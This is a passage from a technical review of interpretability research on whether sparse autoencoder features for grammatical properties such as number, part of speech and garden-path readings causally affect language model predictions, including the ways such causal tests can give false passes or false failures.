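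Both continuations of an ambiguous sentence are grammatical, so reversing the model's preference changes its reading without making it choose an ungrammatical form. Hanna and Mueller also wrote versions with only one reading. For example, "After the politician rejected the bill" can be followed by a comma but not by "was", because "rejected" needs an object. They used these versions only to check the unmodified model. Ablating the object features on these versions would test whether the model needs those features to rule out "was".

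### Questions about the same sentences

Hanna and Mueller also asked whether the model uses the same features to answer questions about a garden-path sentence. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", for example, the correct answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no. Pythia gave the same answer to every question, so they studied only Gemma. It correctly answered 83.3 per cent of the questions about "knew" sentences and 70.9 per cent of those about "signed" sentences.

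The features that affected the choice between "Yes" and "No" were almost entirely different from those that had affected the next word. The two sets shared no features for the "knew" sentences, and the overlap was 0.2 per cent for the "signed" sentences. Many of the strongest question features simply promoted "Yes" or "No", and some were active on expressions such as "Certainly". Amplifying and ablating the subject and object features changed accuracy very little.

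The preprint of *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms* (2024) also ablated the ten strongest features for each reading. Ablating features from the same sentence type changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, or one question out of 48. The largest changes came from features for another structure, as in "The woman brought the mail was", where "brought the mail" means "who was brought the mail". Ablating the features for the correct reading of this structure lowered accuracy on the "signed" questions to 60.4 per cent, and ablating those for the mistaken reading raised it to 79.2 per cent. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they amount to only five and four questions, respectively.

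In the preprint, Hanna and Mueller also compared features that affect a probe with features that affect the model's prediction of the next word. They trained probes to recognise whether the final noun depends on the verb. For each layer, they ranked features by their effect on the probe and kept the top ones, matching the number that affected the prediction. In the fourth and fifth layers, 35 to 45 per cent of the features that affected the prediction were also on the probe's list, far more than expected by chance. If the same is true of number and gender, the probe-based lists of Brinkmann and colleagues would contain some of the features that affect the model's output and miss many others.

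### Tests across languages in 2026

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, measured word preferences on held-out pairs in 15 languages, though not every construction exists in all of them. They decided against SAEs because other researchers had found interpretable features even in untrained models, and because the features can change from one SAE training run to the next. Instead, they trained directions so that a swap along them changes the model's prediction. They trained each direction on pairs in one language and tested it on 100 new pairs in each language. The four models have between 1 and 3.4 billion parameters. The pairs cover three constructions:

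- subject-verb agreement, as in "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet"
- pronoun gender, as in "James lied because" and "Mary lied because", which call for "he" and "she"
- gaps after question words, as in "I know that she saw" and "I know what she saw", where only the first needs an object.

Directions trained on one language also worked in others, with significantly larger effects than the controls. In one control, the researchers scored unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run", instead of the correct forms. In the other, they applied the direction to a different construction. In all three constructions, transfer was stronger between languages with more similar syntax.

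Training optimises a direction for its effect, so success in the training language is not very informative. Success in a language left out of training is more informative because it shows that the models handle these constructions partly along shared directions, though not that any SAE feature lies along them. Researchers could test that by training a direction and an SAE on the same model and layer and measuring the angle between the direction and the SAE's features.

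*Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) examines German definite articles, whose form depends on both gender and case. It tests how intervening on the change from one article to another affects the other combinations of gender and case.

### Which properties have passed

The strength of the evidence for SAE features differs greatly from one property to another.

| Property | Measured outcome | Separate from feature selection? |
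|---|---|---|
| English subject number | Preference between verb forms | Yes, held-out pairs |
| Subjects, objects and clause ends in English | Preference between two readings | Almost entirely, on a much larger set of sentences |
| Number, gender and tense in translation | Probe's classification of the translation | New sentences, but with strength adjusted by results |
| Past tense and linking verbs in English | GPT-4o's comparison of two texts | New texts, but no pairs |
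| Number, gender, tense and case in up to 23 languages | Probe's classification of activations | No, selected for their effect on the same probes |

Only the features for English number have passed a test on held-out pairs that call for different grammatical forms. The garden-path features have passed a similar test, but it compared two grammatical readings. Zhang and colleagues measured the right kind of preference for "himself" and "herself", but they used a few dozen inputs and did so mainly to compare ways of matching intervention strength.

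The interventions on past-tense and linking-verb features provide some evidence that these features affect generated text, but none about grammatical preference. Brinkmann and colleagues found case features shared by many languages, but their translation test covered only number, gender and tense. Jing and colleagues found features matching the passive voice, relative clauses and the inversion of subject and auxiliary in questions, but did not intervene on them.

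No one appears to have published a test, on held-out pairs, of SAE features for any of these three constructions, or for case, determiner-noun agreement, or the link between a question word and its gap. Hardy and Padó included the last two, but they looked for features that respond to violations. This area is changing quickly, so such a test may already exist.

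## Part-of-speech features in artificial grammars

No one can list every word that may grammatically follow an English phrase, so it is hard to say exactly what a grammatical feature should do. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, avoided this problem by training small models on artificial languages whose rules they wrote. They knew the category of every word and what could follow it, so they could predict a feature's effect before intervening. For example, if only nouns can follow an adjective, raising an adjective feature should make nouns more likely.

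Menon and colleagues held a feature at a fixed value while the model generated text freely, then counted how often each part of speech appeared and how many sentences followed the grammar's rules. They did not use minimal pairs or measure a preference margin.

### Three languages with known rules

The most relevant of the three languages is a simple fragment of English with six parts of speech and ten words in each. In ordinary words, one of its sentences might be "old dogs chase them often". It has no agreement, tense or relative clauses, so it can't be used to test number features. Its rules allow these continuations:

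| Current word | What can come next |
|---|---|
| Adjective | Noun |
| Verb | Anything except another verb |
| Adverb | Conjunction, another adverb or the end |
| Noun or pronoun as subject | Conjunction or verb |
| Noun or pronoun as object | Conjunction, adverb or the end |
| Conjunction between noun phrases | Noun, pronoun or adjective |
| Conjunction between verb phrases | Verb |

The second language consists of correctly nested brackets of two kinds. The third consists of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its one, two or three arguments. To write a complete expression, a model must track how many arguments are still missing. For example, an operator that takes three arguments still needs one more after two digits.

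For each language, Menon and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and 128 entries per activation vector. More than 99 per cent of the strings these models produced were valid. The SAEs decomposed the first layer's output into 128 to 1,024 features.

Menon and colleagues looked through the features by hand, guessed what each one marked, and calculated the correlation between its activation and that guess, where 1 is a perfect match. They report the strength of ten matches, including:

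| What the feature marks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Adverbs | 0.999 |
| Adjectives | 0.985 |
| Verbs | 0.964 |
| Conjunctions | 0.932 |
| One more arithmetic expression needed | 0.972 |

### Holding a feature at a fixed value

For each feature, Menon and colleagues found its highest absolute value $v_{\max}$ in 1,280 sequences. They clamped the feature at every token to one of eleven equally spaced values from $-v_{\max}$ to $v_{\max}$. The middle value, zero, ablates the feature. They included negative values, which the SAE never produces itself, in case a feature worked in the opposite direction from the one they expected.

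Holding the adjective feature at each of the eleven values did not visibly change the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences in the model's output. The same was true of the verb, adverb and conjunction features. If the model relied on the adjective feature alone to identify adjectives, holding that feature at its maximum would have made the model write one noun after another.

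The arithmetic feature also had no effect. Menon and colleagues gave the model four unfinished sequences, which needed one, two, four and eight more expressions, and clamped the feature to $-v_{\max}$, zero and $v_{\max}$. The model wrote the correct number of expressions in all 12 cases.

They therefore report causal tests of four part-of-speech features and one arithmetic feature, and none for the bracket language. All five features failed, but five is too few to support their broader claim that "the bulk of features" have no causal effect. They also chose the features by hand, so the five are not a random sample of the matches.

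Counting words in generated text can also miss a real effect. In a hypothetical example, the model gives nouns a total probability of 0.999 after an adjective and everything else 0.001, a margin of 6.9. If an ablation changes these probabilities to 0.98 and 0.02, the margin falls to 3.9. Despite this large drop, the model would still continue correctly after 49 of every 50 adjectives, so a chart of its output would hardly change. With only ten words per category, the total probability of nouns after an adjective would have been easy to measure directly.

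The SAE could also be part of the reason. The four part-of-speech features come from an SAE with 1,024 features, of which up to 128 can be active at once, the same as the number of entries in the vector. Many active features could each carry part of the information that a word is an adjective. Clamping several of them together would have tested this, but Menon and colleagues report only single-feature tests for these ordinary SAEs.

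### A training term for causal features

Menon and colleagues argue that SAE training should take the model's later computation into account. They added a third term to the usual terms for reconstruction and sparseness:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}}$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the second and third terms. To calculate the causal term, they pair each token with the token in the same sequence that has the most similar feature activations. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the two lists of activations, and let $g(z)$ be the next-word scores that the model produces when it continues from the SAE's reconstruction. The term is:

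$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = \text{MSE}\Big(g\big(\lambda z_1 + (1-\lambda) z_2\big),\; \lambda\, g(z_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(z_2)\Big)$$

MSE is the mean squared difference, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The first expression mixes the activations and then runs the rest of the model, while the second runs the model on each list and then mixes the results. Suppose a noun has a score of 6 after the first token and 2 after the second. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixed activations should give it a score of 4. If they give it 2, that noun contributes a squared error of $(4 - 2)^2 = 4$.

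The term therefore rewards features whose effects are proportional to the change in their activation. It doesn't directly reward large effects, because a feature with no effect on the later layer would add nothing to this error. Menon and colleagues chose not to maximise each feature's effect, since this could produce features that change many things at once.

### Features with the predicted effects

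With the extra term, Menon and colleagues again found features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and this time clamping them changed the text. Raising a single adjective feature made nouns more common, verb features made verbs less common, and adverb features made conjunctions and further adverbs more common. All three effects agree with the grammar's rules. They also show that the test can detect a large effect, which makes the earlier null results more informative.

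The comparison is fair only for adjectives. In further experiments, Menon and colleagues clamped features in groups of two or more, with up to 15 adjective features, 5 verb features or 13 adverb features in a group. They don't report the effect of clamping a single verb or adverb feature from these SAEs, so the extra term may not be the only reason these features worked when the ordinary ones had not.

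The share of grammatical sentences fell sharply as soon as the mix of parts of speech differed clearly from normal. Menon and colleagues link this to the difficulty of separating properties that always occur together in the training data.

But some of the damage comes from clamping the feature at every token. A noun can never follow another noun in this language, so an adjective feature that made nouns follow every word would produce ungrammatical sentences. Every sentence also needs a verb, so a verb feature that suppressed all verbs would make every sentence ungrammatical. A fairer test would raise the adjective feature on a single verb. A noun can follow a verb, so an effective feature could make nouns more likely there without breaking any rule.

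### Why only three parts of speech

In this grammar, an adjective, verb or adverb alone determines which categories can follow it. What can follow a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object, and what can follow a conjunction depends on the phrases it joins. For nouns and conjunctions, the model therefore has to use attention to look at earlier words.

Menon and colleagues think the causal term favours the first group because it rewards proportional effects. Attention is strongly nonlinear, while the multilayer perceptron has a single, milder nonlinear step, so features that act through the perceptron fit the term more easily. The bracket and arithmetic languages depend heavily on attention, and the SAEs trained on them with the causal term had no interpretable features.

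To check this explanation, they set an adjective feature to its maximum and applied the resulting changes to the second layer one part at a time. If $x$ is the vector that enters that layer, its output is approximately:

$$x + \text{attn}(x) + \text{MLP}\big(x + \text{attn}(x)\big)$$

They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the resulting next-word probabilities were from those of the normal run and from those of the run with all the changes.

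| Part changed | Distance from normal run | Distance from fully changed run |
|---|---|---|
| The vector $x$ itself | 0.001 | 1.37 |
| Attention output | 0.00009 | 1.38 |
| Perceptron output | 1.29 | 0.0065 |
| Perceptron output, with only its input from attention changed | 1.44 | 0.04 |
| Perceptron output, with only its input from $x$ changed | 0.0048 | 1.53 |

The first three rows support the explanation, because changing the perceptron's output reproduces almost the whole effect, but the last two rows contradict it. If the feature bypassed attention, changing only the perceptron's input from $x$ should have been enough. The table shows that this had almost no effect, while changing only the input from attention had a large one. Menon and colleagues say the results are as they expected, so they may have swapped the labels of these two rows. If the labels are correct, the feature works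 through attention, and their explanation for the three categories is wrong.

### How far the results carry over

SAE quality varied greatly with the training settings. The table gives the percentage of the models' output strings that were valid when the models ran on the reconstructions of TopK SAEs, averaged over several SAEs. The columns differ in which vectors Menon and colleagues normalised (rescaled to a standard size).

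| Language | None | Inputs and feature directions | Inputs only | Inputs and reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 49.3 | 3.5 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| Arithmetic | 99.9 | 69.1 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| English fragment | 92.5 | 50.1 | 80.8 | 0.4 |

SAEs that used a sparseness penalty instead of TopK did much worse, with at most 1.1 per cent valid strings for English. But poor reconstruction probably doesn't explain the null results, because Menon and colleagues analysed only SAEs that reconstructed well, and the part-of-speech features came from a TopK SAE without normalisation, the best setting for English.

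A more serious limitation is that they examined only one place in a two-layer model. By the end of the first layer, the model may already have used a word's adjective category to predict a noun. An adjective feature found there could be left over from that computation, like the number information that remains on BERT's nouns in later layers. SAEs on the word embeddings could show whether the same category matters earlier.

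Menon and colleagues expect similar failures in larger models, and point out that their SAEs resemble larger ones in some respects. For example, the reconstruction error of the TopK SAEs falls as a power law in the number of features. These similarities don't show that the same share of matches would fail in a model trained on real text, where words have several meanings and a category such as "noun" affects predictions in many more ways.

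Some features in pretrained models do pass causal tests, such as the number features found by Marks and colleagues and by Solinsky and Pakhomov. Outside grammar, *Steering LLMs?* reports that features chosen with labelled examples can steer generated text nearly as well as a standard fine-tuning method. These findings are compatible with Menon and colleagues' results, because the number features had been screened for their effect on the verb, whereas Menon and colleagues chose features only because they matched a category. Choosing part-of-speech features in a pretrained model in the same way, and then testing their effect on the next word, would give a more direct comparison.

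The type of SAE may also affect which features pass. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) reuse the English fragment and argue that each SAE design can find only concepts arranged in a certain way. For example, a TopK SAE uses the same number of features for every token, which suits categories that all need the same number of dimensions. They suggest that this kind of bias could explain the missing causal effects.

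*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), a self-published study of a toy network without language, reports that up to 77 per cent of recovered features were inert. That figure represents 17 of 22 best matches in a deliberately degraded SAE, only one of which met the study's own standard for recovery. In a repeat run, 3 of 18 were inert.

Later work has brought artificial grammars closer to ordinary text. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) uses a grammar to generate natural-language sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controls how often these properties occur together. Researchers could use this data to test a past-tense feature when tense is independent of the other properties, and again when past-tense sentences are mostly negative. If the feature still matched tense closely in the second test, but intervening on it changed sentiment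 instead of tense, they would know that it had matched tense only because past tense and negative sentiment usually occurred together.

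## Why the test and the category match disagree

A feature can match a category almost perfectly and still have no effect when researchers change it, as happened with the part-of-speech features in the artificial grammar. Sometimes the model doesn't use the feature. In other cases the feature or its category does have a role but the test misses it, which is a false failure. The test can also produce a false pass, where the intervention moves the preference margin although the model doesn't normally rely on the feature.

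### Duplicate features

If several features carry the same category, the others can make up for the loss of any one of them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives the clearest measurement of this effect, though not for grammar. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the paper's SAEs reconstruct it from many features. The researchers took the 50 features whose ablation did the most harm and removed only the part of each that lies along this direction. Removing these parts one feature at a time raised the model's loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token) by amounts that add up to 0.28. Removing all 50 at once raised it by 4.43, about 16 times as much.

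Group ablation exposes this kind of failure. Let $E(G)$ be the fall in the preference margin after ablating a whole group $G$, and $E(j)$ the fall after ablating feature $j$ alone. The comparison is:

$$I(G) = E(G) - \sum_{j \in G} E(j)$$

If $I(G)$ is well above zero, the features can replace one another, and the single-feature tests underestimated their effects. Good candidates for the group are features that are active on the same nouns or have similar directions. The group needs a random control of the same size.

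### A narrower feature on the same word

Absorption is harder to notice, because the broad feature looks inactive. Suppose an SAE has a plural feature and a separate feature for the word "children". Because "children" is always plural, the SAE can build the plural direction into the "children" feature. This word then requires one active feature instead of two, which training for sparsity rewards. The plural feature remains active on "dogs" and "cars" but not on "children".

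In this example, ablating the plural feature at "children" changes nothing because its value there is already zero, and neither does a swap with "child". The "children" feature now supplies the plural direction, so the model may still read it from the vector. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as absent information. Published work on number features does not seem to measure absorption. Test sentences tend to use common nouns, which are probably the most likely to have features of their own.

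One check is to report the effect separately for each noun. If the feature has the expected effect on nouns where it is active and fails only where it is inactive, the failures are weak evidence about its role. A second check is to measure how much each active feature contributes along the plural direction $v$, estimated, for example, as the average difference between plural and singular nouns. Feature $j$ contributes $z_j\,(d_j \cdot v)$. If the "children" feature has the value 5 and $d_j \cdot v = 0.6$, it contributes 3, and a researcher can swap that feature too.

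### Compensation in later layers

An ablation may remove information that later layers restore from another source. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied a well-known example in GPT-2, where the model should predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". According to the earlier study that mapped this mechanism, three attention heads copy the right name to the output, and another eight are backups that can do so when the main heads are switched off. Ablating only the main heads would therefore underestimate their normal role. Makelov and colleagues intervened on whole groups of heads with a shared function for a stronger effect, and they put the backup heads in the same group as the main ones.

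Researchers can detect compensation by running the ablation twice. In the first run, the later layers respond freely. In the second, researchers hold the outputs of the later attention heads and perceptrons at their values from the unmodified run, so that only the direct effect on the prediction remains. If the margin falls by 0.3 in the first run and by 1.5 in the second, the later layers restored 1.2 in the first run. The second run can miss a feature that works entirely through later layers, because such a feature has no direct effect.

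### Information in the reconstruction error

The SAE may fail to capture the category, which then stays in the reconstruction error during the intervention. The usual figure for how much an SAE explains can hide this. Write $w_1$ for the share of variance along the dominant direction. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is then a weighted average:

$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

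SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost exactly, so its term is close to zero. In Qwen, the rest makes up about 0.11 per cent of the variance. Even if the SAE misses a third of it, the total goes up by less than 0.04 per cent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports these percentages:

| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Unexplained overall | Unexplained in the rest |
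|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 81.9 | 2.0 | 11.3 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6 | 4.7 | 20.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2 | 0.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 0.04 | 33.0 |

The difference between "dog" and "dogs" probably lies mostly in the rest, so the last column is more relevant to grammar. A third of the number information isn't necessarily missing in Qwen, because an SAE can rebuild some distinctions much better than others. These SAEs are also small, with four features per entry of the activation vector. In the released Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI GPT-2 SAEs, the two measures of unexplained variance differ by only 2 to 5 per cent when the GPT-2 figure is calculated on the normalised activations its SAEs use.

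A direct check is to leave every feature alone and swap only the error:

$$h' = h + (\epsilon^{\text{other}} - \epsilon)$$

If this moves the preference between "is" and "are", the error carries information about grammatical number that the model can use. Makelov and colleagues ran an ablation version on the names task, replacing each activation with its average over all prompts plus the error for that prompt. If the error contains nothing useful, performance should fall as far as it does with the average alone. It fell nearly that far with SAEs trained on sentences from the task, but not with SAEs trained on general web text, so the errors of the web-text SAEs still contained information about the names.

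### The wrong token or layer

A feature can also fail the test because the model uses the information at a different token. Arora and colleagues traced how Pythia-1b predicts "any" or "some" after sentences such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" and "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed". "Any" is grammatical only after the first. The information about negation moves from "No" to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones. Ablating a negation feature on "No" in a late layer would therefore have little effect on the prediction.

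The agreement experiments in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* may contain such a failure. For four models, the researchers changed features at every token of the prompt, and each model had at least one set of features that could reverse the choice of verb. For Pythia-160M, they changed features only at the last token, and no set reversed the choice. They intervened halfway through the network, where information about the subject's number may not yet have reached the last token. This SAE may also lack an effective number feature, and the published results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

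Before testing any feature, researchers can swap the whole activation vector at a given token and layer. If the swap leaves the verb unchanged, the model is not getting the subject's number from that vector alone, so a null result for a single feature there is uninformative. Repeating the swap across tokens and layers shows where to test features.

### Damage from one dominant direction

The most common worry about false passes is that removing a feature damages the model generally. Random controls do not always expose this, because removing some SAE features does far more damage than removing random ones, for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

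These features come from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the vector at a few tokens, often the first. They act as attention sinks, drawing attention from other tokens. Because the values are so large, a single direction accounts for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models tested in the paper.

An SAE can rebuild one direction in many ways. Let $v$ be the dominant direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1, and take two features with the directions:

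$$d_{+} = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_{-} = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

With $\theta = 60°$, these are $0.5v + 0.87u$ and $0.5v - 0.87u$. If both features have the value 100, their parts along $u$ cancel and their sum is exactly $100v$. One feature that points along $v$ would give the same result with a value of 100. The reconstruction loss is zero either way, and TopK limits how many features are active but doesn't penalize large values. The choice of $u$ doesn't affect the loss either, and a model with hundreds of dimensions has an enormous number of possible $u$, so each training run ends up with different features.

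The same example shows how the damage arises. Removing both features leaves an error of 100 along $v$ and none along $u$, whereas removing only $d_{+}$ leaves an error of 50 along $v$ and 87 along $u$, because $d_{+}$ no longer cancels the other feature's contribution along $u$. The ablation therefore moves the vector in a direction unrelated to the original activation. At steeper angles, removing one feature leaves a larger total error than removing both.

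In four models, removing only the parts of the features that lie outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the damage from removing the whole features. Most of the damage therefore does not come from losing the dominant direction, and broken cancellation is a good explanation for it.

To measure how stable the features are, the researchers trained SAEs from different random starting points and counted features from two SAEs as a match if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features that did the most damage had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Four more models gave similar results. The two Gemma-2 models, in which the dominant direction is weaker, showed the opposite pattern, with matches for 87 and 92 per cent of the top features.

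Two further experiments support this explanation. A penalty on the size of feature values, which discourages the cancelling arrangement, raised the share of GPT-2's top 50 features with a match from 6 to 95 per cent, with almost no change in sparseness or reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards (the paper's "bypass") raised the share to between 73 and 99.5 per cent in every affected model.

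One of the simpler remedies for an existing SAE is to drop every feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This removes 0.7 to 3.9 per cent of the features in use, and 77.5 to 96 per cent of the new top 50 then have a match. In GPT-2, leaving the first token out of the damage calculation, with no other change, raised the share with a match from 5.5 to 70 per cent. Replacing a feature's positive values with other positive values of the same feature, instead of zero, raised it to 83 per cent in GPT-2 but only to 27.5 per cent in Pythia-1.4B.

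### What the ranking did to agreement features

In an appendix to the same paper, the researchers tested whether this matters for grammar. They built 32,000 prompts from ten sentence templates, 40 subject nouns and 20 other nouns, with each noun in the singular and plural. They ranked features by how much damage ablating them did on ordinary text. From the top 50, they picked the five whose swap had the largest effect on the verb in a separate set of sentences, then tested those five on new templates and words.

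A swap counted as a success if it reversed the choice between "is" and "are" when the values came from a prompt with the other subject number, but not when they came from a prompt where only the distracting noun had changed. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three SAEs per condition.

| Model | Standard top 50 | Top 50 after dropping features near the dominant direction | Top 50 of bypass SAE |
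|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 31.9 | 37.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.1 |

Random groups of active features never succeeded. The first two columns use the same SAEs and the same test, so their results differ only because the candidate lists differ. In Pythia-1.4B, a researcher using the standard ranking would have concluded that the SAE contained no effective number feature, when one was just lower on the list. In this experiment, the high-damage features therefore caused false failures by displacing better candidates, rather than causing false passes. A test that only ablated these features and looked for a weaker preference would be much more prone to false passes.

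The effective features also carried over between training runs. When the researchers replaced them with their closest matches in another SAE, Pythia-1.4B's success rate stayed at 31.9 per cent. Duplicates among the selected features explain little here, because the best feature alone succeeded in 31.8 per cent of cases.

The low rates call for some caution because the score counts only reversals, so it misses swaps that weaken the preference without reversing it. The GPT-2 average of 9 per cent is also rather uncertain, since the rates for the three SAEs were 6, 18 and 3 per cent.

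### Values outside the normal range

The same experiment also shows how much a result can depend on unnatural values. With features near the dominant direction dropped, doubling the difference between the two prompts used in the swap raised success from 9 to 49 per cent in GPT-2, from 32 to 73 per cent in Pythia-1.4B and from 4 to 47 per cent in Qwen. Random features still never succeeded, so the effect was specific to the chosen features, but most of the successes in GPT-2 and Qwen required a change that neither prompt would produce.

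Suppose a plural feature has the value 4 on "dogs" and 0.5 on "dog". A doubled swap changes "dog" to 7.5 and "dogs" to −3, a negative value that no SAE feature can have. As with amplification, a success then shows only that the model can respond to this direction.

A feature value can be normal in one context and abnormal in another, so staying inside the feature's range is not enough. It helps to record the feature's values at the tested token in unmodified sentences of every type, as Solinsky and Pakhomov did when they found that feature 961 followed the wrong noun.

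### Pathways the model does not normally use

An intervention can also change the verb through a route that is inactive in ordinary sentences. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from a 2024 paper by Makelov and others, in which the changed direction combined a component that followed the category but was disconnected from the output with another that could affect the output but was normally dormant. Together they made the intervention work, although neither produced the behavior in the unmodified model.

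A vector with two entries is enough to see how this happens. Let the first entry be +1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, and let the later layers ignore it. The second entry is zero after both, but if it rises, the model favours plural verbs. Now take the direction $a = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and swap the component along it into the singular sentence:

$$h' = h + \big((h^{\text{other}} - h)\cdot a\big)\,a = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

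The second entry was 0 in both sentences, but the swap changed it to 1, and the model now favors a plural verb. The swap did this by adding part of the difference between the sentences' first entries to the second entry.

Swapping the complete vector turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(1, 0)$, so the second entry stays at zero and the verb doesn't change. If a swap along one direction has a clear effect and the whole-vector swap at the same place has none, a dormant pathway is a likely explanation. Other components of the full vector could also cancel a real effect, so it also helps to split the direction into one part that lies within the space where natural singular and plural sentences differ and another that lies outside it. If only the outside part changes the verb when the researcher adds each part alone, the direction does not describe how the model normally chooses the verb.

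SAE features can have the same problem because the encoder sets a feature's value, while the decoder direction determines what the intervention writes. The features that cancel each other around the dominant direction are an extreme case. Changing one of them changes the activation along $u$, even if the activations in the two sentences do not differ along $u$.

### Comparing the feature with a supervised direction

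When a plural feature fails the test, the dictionary may be at fault, or the model may not use number at that token and layer. A supervised direction helps to distinguish these explanations. The researcher finds it from the same activations, using the singular and plural labels instead of an SAE. The swap then uses the formula from the previous example, with the supervised direction as $a$.

| Supervised direction moves the verb | SAE feature moves the verb | Likely explanation |
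|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses number here, and the feature captures at least part of it |
| Yes | No | The model uses number here, but the SAE has split, absorbed or missed it, or the researcher chose the wrong feature |
| No | No | The model probably doesn't use number here, at least along one direction |
| No | Yes | The feature may be a false pass, or the supervised direction may be a poor estimate |

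Testing a supervised adjective direction at the same layer would help show whether the adjective feature in the artificial grammar is inert because the SAE failed or because the two-layer model had already finished using the category.

The answer depends on how the researcher finds the direction. CausalGym compared seven methods in 2024, before SAEs became the usual choice. Arora and colleagues measured each method's effect as the log odds-ratio, which equals the fall in the preference margin. They took the largest effect across tokens at each layer, then averaged over layers and the 29 tasks.

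| Method | Effect, Pythia-70m | Effect, Pythia-6.9b | Selectivity, Pythia-70m | Selectivity, Pythia-6.9b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 7.60 | 9.95 | 2.87 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 2.70 | 3.42 | 2.86 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.12 | 2.91 | 2.15 | 2.85 |
| k-means | 1.20 | 1.87 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| Principal component | 1.16 | 1.81 | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
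| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

DAS trains a direction so that swapping along it makes the model predict the other sentence's word. The probe, the difference in means and linear discriminant analysis use the labels but not the model's output. The k-means and principal-component methods use no labels. Using labels does not guarantee an effect, since linear discriminant analysis hardly beats a random direction.

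The large effects of DAS come partly from its own training. It found some effect even in an untrained version of Pythia-1b. To allow for this, Arora and colleagues repeated the tasks with arbitrary answers, for example "dog" in place of "he" and "give" in place of "she". Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on this control. By that measure, DAS loses its advantage in Pythia-70m, and the probe and the difference in means both do better than DAS in the largest model.

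The control lowers DAS's score more than the other methods' scores, because DAS can train a new direction for "dog" and "give". A probe's direction depends only on how the sentences are grouped, so renaming the answers doesn't change it. Any effect the probe has on "dog" and "give" is therefore accidental and can be negative, so its selectivity can exceed its effect on the original answers.

If a difference-in-means direction changes the model's choice of verb form on new sentences, that is good evidence that the model uses number at that point, because nobody trained the direction to have this effect. If it has no effect, the direction may be poor, and DAS is worth trying. If DAS fails even though its training worked, that is stronger evidence that no single direction there controls the verb. A DAS success still needs to be checked with the arbitrary-answer control.

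### SAEs against supervised dictionaries

Makelov and colleagues extended this comparison from single directions to whole dictionaries. On the names task, they described each prompt by three attributes: the name to predict, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For every value of an attribute, they computed a vector by averaging the activations over the prompts with that value and subtracting the overall average. For number, the vectors would be:

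$$u_{\text{pl}} = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{plural}] - \mathbb{E}[h], \qquad u_{\text{sg}} = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{singular}] - \mathbb{E}[h]$$

To change a singular activation to a plural one, researchers add $u_{\text{pl}} - u_{\text{sg}}$, the difference in means. The advantage of a full dictionary is that they can check whether changing one attribute affects the others.

They then tried to make the same changes with SAE features. For an original prompt $s$ and a target prompt $t$, they looked for a few features to remove from the first activation ($R$) and a few to add from the second ($A$), so that the result came as close as possible to the target activation:

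$$\min_{R,\,A} \Big\lVert\, h_s - \sum_{i \in R} z_i^{s} d_i + \sum_{i \in A} z_i^{t} d_i - h_t \,\Big\rVert_2, \qquad |R \cup A| \le k$$

In the main comparison, the researchers set $k$ to 2 so that they could remove one feature and add one, as with the supervised vectors. The TopK SAEs had three active features per activation, matching the number of attributes. The researchers counted a change as accurate if the model then predicted the same word as it did after a swap of the true activation. They also measured how much of the original activation each change replaced, because overwriting all of it would succeed without separating the attributes.

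SAEs with the older sparsity penalty did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, came close to it, as did TopK SAEs especially. These SAEs were all trained on the task's own sentences. Penalty SAEs trained on web text did even worse. SAEs with random, untrained feature directions also did much worse, so the trained features had captured something useful.

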